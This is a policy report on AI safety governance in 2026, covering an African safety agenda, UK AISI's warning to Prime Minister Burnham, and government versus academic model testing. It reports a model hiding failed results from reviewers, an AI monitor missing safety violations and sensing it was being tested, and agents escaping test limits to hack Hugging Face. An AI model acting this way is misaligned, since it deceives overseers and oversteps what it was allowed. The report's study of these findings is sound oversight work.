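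The two reports used different methods, but both found that governments had made more progress in creating institutions and joining international discussions than in deciding what should happen after a model fails a test.

### The African proposal

African researchers had little part in setting the international agenda. No African institution appears among the contributors to the Singapore Consensus. The World Internet Conference assessed only three African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa. Schwab and colleagues found no relevant measure in South Africa, whose government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April 2026.

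In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) reported that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that none had a dedicated safety institute. They proposed an African AI Safety Institute, a policy centred on the human rights of the most vulnerable, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

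The language tests would fit easily into existing evaluation programmes. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language that was rare in its training data. Developers have little commercial reason to test languages that few of their paying customers use, and a British or American institute has little national security reason to do so.

Other questions depend on local politics. Segun and colleagues describe how altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections and inflamed ethnic tensions. In Uganda, police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. Most frontier safety programmes study criminals or terrorists who misuse AI. They have focused less on governments that use it to suppress dissent,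 which is an awkward subject for a government institute to study.

Segun and colleagues also worry about dependence on foreign companies. Huawei, for example, planned to invest $430 million in African data centres. Tests of a model's abilities do not show whether a country could switch to another supplier or persuade a foreign company to withdraw a dangerous system. Economists and political scientists would need to study those questions, but the Singapore Consensus excluded policy research, and UK AISI's agenda was mostly technical.

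The African proposal overlaps considerably with the larger programmes. Segun and colleagues grouped risks under the same three headings as the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. An African institute could add to the international network's research on synthetic content by studying how deepfakes spread in local languages and whether people believe them, which would be difficult from London or San Francisco.

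## Direct advice to the British prime minister, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the British government moved its main source of advice on frontier AI into the prime minister's office. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. On 29 November, the two directors of UK AISI warned him in a letter that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. He repeated their warning to MPs the next day and proposed an international agreement.

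### The advisers around Burnham

Burnham launched an AI Taskforce on 24 July and appointed Patrick Vallance to chair it. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and better public services. Burnham also moved UK AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the Taskforce is based.

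Vallance reports directly to Burnham and can raise concerns with him. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. The Cabinet Office did not mention any budget or grants under the chair's control. As Government Chief Scientific Adviser until 2023, Vallance gave ministers independent scientific advice. He now helps to deliver a strategy that ministers have chosen, which emphasises growth, as his 2023 review of digital regulation did.

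Jade Leung advised Burnham on risk as well as growth. Until the end of September she worked full-time as both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and UK AISI's chief technology officer. She gave up both jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Leung had helped build the institute's research programme, but the Cabinet Office described her new work as strategic advice. It promised to appoint another prime minister's adviser "in due course".

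These changes left Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, with a smaller role in advising on AI. She can still advise Burnham and the Cabinet and convene scientists in an emergency, and her office updated its AI scenarios earlier in the year. But she does not run the Taskforce or UK AISI. In July, the Cabinet Office mentioned her post only as one that Vallance used to hold.

### Warnings and money in October

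Narayan gave a speech about the dangers of advanced AI seven weeks before the directors wrote their letter. He told developers to listen when their own scientists warned of serious dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, the Cabinet Office said the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look for ways to identify and report near misses, and it promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

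UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

Events had already put pressure on ministers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 24 October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced much of the AI money in his coming Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed these items under AI security:

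| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| National vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
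| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund |

These add up to £415 million. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It did not break down that sum. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) gave a total of more than £700 million, which also covered support for British technology firms.

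Of the £500 million, only the £120 million (24%) for UK AISI clearly includes research on the safety of frontier AI, and the Treasury did not separate that research from testing and standards. The biosecurity lab will also do research, but it will use AI to study biological threats, so its scientists may never examine whether an AI system is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it.

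Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put UK AISI's share of the government's 2025 spending plans at £240 million. The new money adds half as much again, or nearly two years of funding at the £66 million a year that the institute reports. The Treasury did not promise any of it to outside researchers, so an academic hoping for a successor to the Alignment Project had no guarantee of a grant, even though the institute was better funded.

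### The letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither Vallance nor Leung signed it. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The two directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

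Part of their evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. It also cites Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both figures suggest a rapid change in how the companies work, but they are indirect measures of progress. OpenAI's figure shows how much its agents were used, and a company can spend heavily on agents that contribute little. Anthropic's depends on what it means for AI to "lead" a piece of work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that people supervised this work and that it had used its own models' ratings to make the estimate. The directors went further, telling Burnham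 there was evidence that using AI to build the next models was speeding up development.

UK AISI had also found that the length of cyber task that AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. These tests measure hacking, so they support the claim that AI is improving faster but don't show that AI research is the cause.

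De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, Faisal reports. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as quoted by The Straits Times, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The two problems could make each other worse. If AI systems do more of AI development, it may speed up while the people responsible see less of it. They would have less time to study each model before the next arrived, and might have to rely on AI to check AI. The UK AI Security Institute had been studying one version of this danger since at least April, when it published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

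Faisal also describes the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows why relying on AI to check AI is risky. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Plausible excuses in that reasoning may have made violations look acceptable. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its behaviour in the tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

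In their main conclusion, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the directors said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once the acceleration was "already under way".

This was a stronger statement than McLean's office made before the Bletchley summit, when it found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from frontier AI. De Zoete and Burnikell were writing about a broader danger, which need not end in catastrophe, but they said they believed it could happen, rather than only that they could not rule it out. In the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, they did not say how likely they thought it was.

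### What Burnham announced

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other committees. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, and said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He had asked UK AISI to publish its letter that afternoon. He also sent the MPs his own letter, the *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

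Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He hoped its members would agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
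- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, which Faisal says is on 14 and 15 December in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it. He announced no new money for research.

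The first guardrail is much harder to meet than the others. A company can report an incident or let in an outside tester whenever it chooses, but Burnham's scientists had just told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. No frontier model would clearly pass if the G20 made the guardrail a condition for release. Treating it as a goal would require governments to pay for much more research on alignment and interpretability, or persuade companies to do so.

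The second half of the first guardrail is more practical. Researchers already work on monitoring and interrupting AI systems. A standard could specify how reliably a monitor must catch dangerous behaviour and require the developer to show that people can still shut the system down. UK AISI's control team studies such questions, so the institute had relevant experience for writing the standards.

### What the letter could have changed

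HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) came out on 28 October, a month before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused the Budget spending. The Treasury had already funded UK AISI to develop technical standards before Burnham made them part of his diplomacy and set a deadline for publishing details.

Most of the guardrails had precedents too. In October the Cabinet Office had raised the danger of AI systems evading human oversight, the need to report incidents and near misses, and the usefulness of verification. Staff at AI companies had publicly given a similar warning earlier in the year, in an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier development. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, as thezvi recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

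Burnham had other recent reasons to act. A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he told MPs that AI tools had probably enabled it. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were.

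The timing suggests that the institute had already warned Burnham before the letter. A government would struggle to plan a cabinet committee, a G20 initiative and four agreed principles between a Sunday and a Monday afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office also referred to Burnham's conversations with UK AISI "over recent days". De Zoete and Burnikell probably wrote down what they or their colleagues had already told him, in a form he could publish.

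The letter most clearly affected how Burnham explained his decision. He used the directors' words for his central claim, and the authority of government scientists made that claim harder to dismiss as a politician's alarm. The institute's advice as a whole may also have influenced the decision itself. Nothing in the October announcements resembled the cabinet committee or the compact, so conversations with UK AISI could have helped persuade him to propose them. The cyber attack or his calls with the companies could also have helped persuade him, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

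### The case for warning early

De Zoete and Burnikell's remark about late evidence is the best argument for publishing their warning before they were sure. If a sharp acceleration becomes visible only after it has begun, a government that waits for proof will have little time to prepare. International agreements take a long time to negotiate, even when countries want them. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

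A government can reasonably prepare for a danger it thinks unlikely. A £1 million safeguard that would prevent £100 million of damage is worth buying if the chance of that damage is above 1%. This reasoning works well for cheap measures that a government can reverse, such as incident reporting or an emergency rehearsal. It is less helpful for expensive measures, such as stopping the development of more capable models, because the answer then depends heavily on a probability that the directors did not supply.

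Publishing the advice also let outside researchers challenge the directors' reasoning and let MPs ask Burnham what he had done in response. It showed academics which gaps the government's scientists thought most serious, including how to tell whether today's safety methods will work on stronger models.

The risk is that the public loses trust in such warnings. A quiet few years would not prove the directors wrong, because "could advance faster" is compatible with almost any outcome, but the public might still remember a false alarm. They may then ignore a later warning based on better evidence. De Zoete and Burnikell could reduce this risk by saying in advance which measurements would make them more or less worried, such as a change in the doubling time on their cyber tests.

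### Adviser, tester and author of standards

By the end of November, UK AISI was advising the prime minister, testing companies' models and drafting standards for an international negotiation. These jobs require much the same expertise. Together they give the institute a political role that a laboratory does not usually have.

One concern is that the jobs create demand for each other. The directors told Burnham that safety methods were inadequate, and he responded by offering their institute's services to companies and other governments. The directors may be right about the methods, and the institute already had its Budget money. But its staff now have a professional interest in governments continuing to see the danger as serious, and in standards that favour the kinds of test they know how to run.

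Another problem is that the institute's findings now support a prime minister's diplomatic campaign. Burnham asked for the letter's publication on the afternoon he launched the campaign, and his office published it too. If the institute later found that progress had slowed, it would have to tell its most powerful supporter that the case for his compact had weakened. The institute's move into his office in July makes it easier to get good access, but it also makes it harder to give him that news.

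Standards also involve choices that science cannot settle. Researchers can measure how often an AI reviewer misses safety violations, but whether a miss rate of 19% or 1% is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed violation could do, who would suffer it and what people would lose if the model stayed off the market. Elected governments should make that choice, but scientists who write a pass mark into a draft standard may largely make it for them, because ministers are unlikely to rewrite a technical threshold.

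These concerns have good answers. UK AISI is drafting standards for governments to discuss and cannot impose them. NIST in the United States also combines testing with work on standards. Few people outside the companies have enough experience of testing frontier models to do either job well, so splitting the jobs between two bodies could leave both short of staff.

Ministers could limit the problem without separating the jobs. The institute could specify how to measure a risk and let governments set the acceptable level. Burnham could also ask McLean for a second opinion on the institute's evidence, including how far it depends on what companies report about themselves. Her office does not need access to the companies' models to do this, and it had already raised the question of commercial interests in 2023.

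### Responses up to early December

Journalists had been asking about the institute's position before the letter appeared. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the institute kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as those countries developed more powerful agents, but was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Burnham's announcements made its position harder, since other governments and AI companies could now see it as writing rules they might have to follow.

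In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) presented the letter's authors in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* as the people who know most about AI safety, and wrote that the letter had raised eyebrows around the world. His newspaper, Jyllands-Posten, also noted that Burnham's government had until then taken a more relaxed approach to AI than the rest of Europe.

Burnham tried not to sound alarmist, telling MPs that the outlook was "not all doom" and that AI could improve healthcare and create good jobs. By 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) was treating his warning as a matter of party politics.

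## Government testing and academic research compared

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which a university could not have done without OpenAI's cooperation. But university researchers can usually publish their methods in full, and they can study subjects that might embarrass a company or a minister.

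### Five points of comparison

| | Government testing | Academic research |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Ministers set the remit, and the institute's staff choose tests within it | Researchers, although funders often set a theme |
| Who sees the model | Staff, sometimes before release or without safeguards | Anyone, but usually only the version on sale or one the developer lets people download |
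| Who may publish | The institute, within the limits of national security and its agreements with companies | Researchers, unless a funder or company has set conditions |
| Who can repeat the work | Usually only people with the same access | Other researchers, if they can get the data, the model and enough computing power |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through a department's budget | Taxpayers, universities, charities and sometimes companies |

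Access to the model affects most of the other rows, because a company that shares confidential information will want some control over what people write about it. In June, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without company involvement. METR needed no permission for these because anyone could download the models. How freely evaluators can publish may therefore depend more on how the developer released the model than on who employs them.

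### The case for government testing

A government institute can sometimes find a danger before a model is released. If its testers discover that the model helps people make a pathogen, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before release. An academic who makes the same discovery a month after release may be too late to prevent harm.

Staff with security clearance can also use classified information to design better tests. For example, if an intelligence agency knows which step in making a weapon has usually stopped terrorists, testers can check whether a model helps with that step. An academic without that information might spend months testing steps that anyone could already complete.

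Government testers can also get the attention of people with the power to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. A similar university paper might have spent months in journal review, and officials might never have read it.

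Early access has limits, however. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while a company is developing it or using it internally. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research wrote that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this because the incident happened much earlier in development. A government tester who receives only the model also cannot check the company procedures that some risks depend on, such as whether monitors cover every place where the company uses a model.

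### The case for academic research

Academics' greatest advantage is that outsiders can check their work for mistakes. If a team publishes its questions, its scoring rules and the models' answers, another group can discover that the scoring was too generous or that the models had seen the questions in training. UK AISI relied on this openness in its 2024 tests, when it took most of its cyber exercises from two American universities.

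A professor with a permanent post can also study subjects that a government has reason to avoid, such as its own ministers' use of facial recognition, provided someone will pay for the work.

Academic research falls short of this ideal in practice. Journals prefer new findings to repeated experiments, so few academics build a career on checking other people's results. Companies also withdraw old models and change current ones. Researchers cannot publish a company's model, so their study can become impossible to repeat only a year later, even if they published everything they had.

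### The December network test

Security specialists practise attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Designers often plant a weakness for the attacker to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, the range that the UK's AI Security Institute used in December. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design had also been through a security review. The institute wanted to know whether a model could find a way in and use it unaided.

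EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

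The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no security team watching for intruders. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was still difficult, but only if that model had the same extra access. The best way to measure the error's effect would be to correct it and rerun the test.

Twelve successes out of twelve is a strong result, but the sample is small, and the true success rate could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. The bigger uncertainty is whether the model would do as well on other networks, which more runs on Zero Energy would not resolve.

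Results from Irregular, a private evaluator, point to the same uncertainty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and UK AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", or the setup error may have made UK AISI's network easier to attack. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tasks reflect how well a model avoids detection, a network monitored by people could be considerably harder to attack than UK AISI's.

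Outsiders can read the institute's full report and question its reasoning. They can also see which company's models it tested, which the institute did not disclose in its 2024 results. But they would need a copy of the network and a version of the model without cyber safeguards to repeat the test. Computing would be a smaller obstacle, since a dozen runs at the median price cost about $2,000. The report credits a team rather than individual authors, so readers cannot tell which scientists to ask about a particular decision.

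The result is still useful evidence, because the institute reported the error that weakened its finding and included an older model for comparison. But a company deciding how much to spend on its defences must take more on trust than it would if several laboratories had run the same test.

### The persuasion experiments

UK AISI and universities have worked together more closely on political persuasion. Researchers from UK AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt et al., 2025).

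The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments or using a larger model made less difference. The most effective models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is worrying if voters are to learn from chatbots.

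The government and the researchers probably both influenced the choice of question. Human influence was one of the six risk areas in the institute's research agenda, so the government had a reason to pay for the study. But Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin had already studied AI persuasion as academics, and Chris Summerfield was both an Oxford professor and a research director at the institute. The institute may have influenced the study's size more than its subject, because few university groups could afford to recruit so many people.

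Outsiders can check more of this research than of the network test. Reviewers for Science assessed the research before publication, and its named authors can answer questions. Another team could repeat the method with new participants and a model that anyone can download, without borrowing a secret model or building a company network.

Participants in the experiments may listen to a chatbot for longer than they would at home, so the results do not show how many votes it could change in an election. Academics could investigate the effect on votes without special access to a frontier model.

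### Dependence on companies

UK AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of its access. A company that dislikes a finding can refuse to cooperate next time, and the testers know this. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

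Criticism does not always end access, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to how the company had interpreted a staff survey, including the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic still let METR staff work in its offices from August. UK AISI has also published unflattering findings about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

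These cases are reassuring but hard to generalise from, because the public rarely hears about a test that a company refused to allow. Companies may also mind some findings more than others. A report that a model is very good at hacking alarms the public but also advertises the model's abilities, whereas a report that its safeguards are weaker than a competitor's could drive customers away.

Academics also depend on companies for access to models, research grants and jobs for their students. Company funding for the Alignment Project raised the same worry. Academics can at least work on openly available models, whereas a government institute cannot do its main job without access to the newest models.

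### Dependence on ministers

A minister can change a government institute's research agenda by letter, without needing scientists to agree that the old subjects have become less important. Peter Kyle removed bias from UK AISI's remit in February 2025, and the US commerce secretary rewrote the US institute's tasks four months later.

Ministers also control UK AISI's funding. They increased it in the 2026 Budget, but a future government that wanted to hear less about AI risks could cut it without closing the institute.

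Academics have more protection, because a university can keep paying a professor whose subject has gone out of favour, but it usually cannot replace a large grant.

### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

Public research funders can also depend on companies through their own leaders. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA and helped organise the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his post at ARIA.

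Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Kanishka Narayan dated 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed to the arrangement, and what would stop Clifford from sharing, deliberately or not, commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions. She asked Narayan to reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish the answer.

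Recusal would work reasonably well if Anthropic applied for a grant, because Clifford could leave the room. It is harder to apply to ARIA's general strategy. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so a decision to spend more on one approach could help or harm Anthropic even if the company received no money. Clifford could also learn what researchers are planning before they publish it.

ARIA's structure offers some protection, because programme directors, rather than the chair, devise its programmes and choose the teams. Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position. People who understand both government and AI companies are scarce, but that is a poor reason for one person to hold both jobs at once, since Clifford could have advised ARIA without chairing it.

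The same letter asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. A minister deciding whether to replace those commitments with law would need advice from people with no stake in the outcome.

### Assessors inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack also led companies to offer outsiders closer access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar commitment. Both companies then brought in outside organisations as "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company for weeks or months.

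Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

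| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and there are restrictions on using what employees say |
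| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest round of training by trial and error | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings |

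METR's work at Anthropic produced the first major report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

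The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might have been less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. Outside researchers would need to see the underlying evidence to judge between these explanations.

Outside researchers cannot see much of the evidence from assessments of AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a commercial reason but also a safety one if faster progress is dangerous.

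Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company declined on 4 December because publication could help its competitors. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might keep commercial secrets from the public, but not that this justified keeping them from MPs.

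Byrne's request is reasonable, since a committee can read a document without publishing it. MPs could then check whether the redactions were excessive, but most would need independent specialists to help them judge METR's statistics.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published the terms of its pilot assessment with OpenAI before starting work. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff would have six weeks of access from early December, though Transluce did not consider this access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve the staff and would decide on any request for more access. Transluce could report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepted no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report.

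Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The rule reduces the risk of publishing gossip. It also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its critics, although Apollo Research can say when the company has refused to confirm something.

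Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow access and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought only two of the four groups were really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

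The four groups are not equally independent. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Goodfire's work may still improve OpenAI's models, but it looks more like a contractor's help than an audit.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to having bank examiners work inside the banks they oversee. However, an examiner's authority comes from a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot decide which findings to redact. METR has better access than most academics and probably more freedom to criticise than a contractor, but it works in the building with Anthropic's permission.

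### What academics lack

Academics have too little computing power for some experiments. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun, Nayak and colleagues surveyed academic researchers about their equipment and measured how long it would take to train published models on it. They found that four graphics processors could train the language model Pythia-1B in 18 days, which was faster than many academics expected. But Pythia-1B was tiny even by the standards of 2024, and the same equipment could not train a frontier model.

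Many safety experiments do not require training a large model from scratch. A researcher can test a commercial model by paying for each answer, or study a downloaded one on a few processors. The network test shows that even an advanced cyber experiment can be cheap to run once someone has built it. Computing power is a bigger obstacle for interpretability researchers studying the largest models, and for anyone comparing several ways of training them.

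Access is often the harder problem. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies rarely share the weights of their best models. Solaiman added that a model's performance as an agent depends on the software around it, which can let a weaker model beat a stronger one. Testing the complete system is expensive, and a university may not know exactly what software the company uses.

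Academics also have reason to fear punishment. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research as well as misuse. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may look like a criminal to the company, which can suspend the researcher's account. This may end the project even without a lawsuit.

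### Publication rights and registers of interests

The most urgent change is to limit companies' control over publication. An agreement could let a company remove security details and genuine trade secrets while guaranteeing the assessor's right to publish its conclusions and describe what was removed. METR and Transluce secured much of this. But a company that decides what counts as confidential still has a conflict of interest. An independent arbitrator with security clearance could settle disputes within a few weeks.

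Companies also want time to fix problems before the public hears about them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included this among the seven principles it proposed for assessors. Software security researchers often give companies about 90 days. A similar limit would make sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company had misled the public, because delay would then protect only the company.

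A public register of interests would help with cases like Clifford's. It could list the jobs, shares and grants of anyone who sets research priorities or selects projects, and any decisions they withdrew from. Readers could then see, for example, how the Alignment Project had handled Yoshua Bengio's place on its advisory board when his non-profit won a grant. Registers are cheap, but they only reveal conflicts, so the government would still need a rule for deciding when someone must give up a post.

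### Legal protection and public computing

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. They also wanted researchers protected from losing their accounts, perhaps with universities or other trusted organisations vouching for them. Companies could reasonably worry that criminals would pose as academics. Vouching would reduce that risk, although it could exclude independent researchers.

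Legislators could write the protection into law, making it stronger than a promise that a company might withdraw. The law would need to cover unwelcome findings as well as security flaws. Evidence that a chatbot encourages self-harm may be more useful to the public than the discovery of a programming error, but harder to fit into a scheme designed for reporting bugs.

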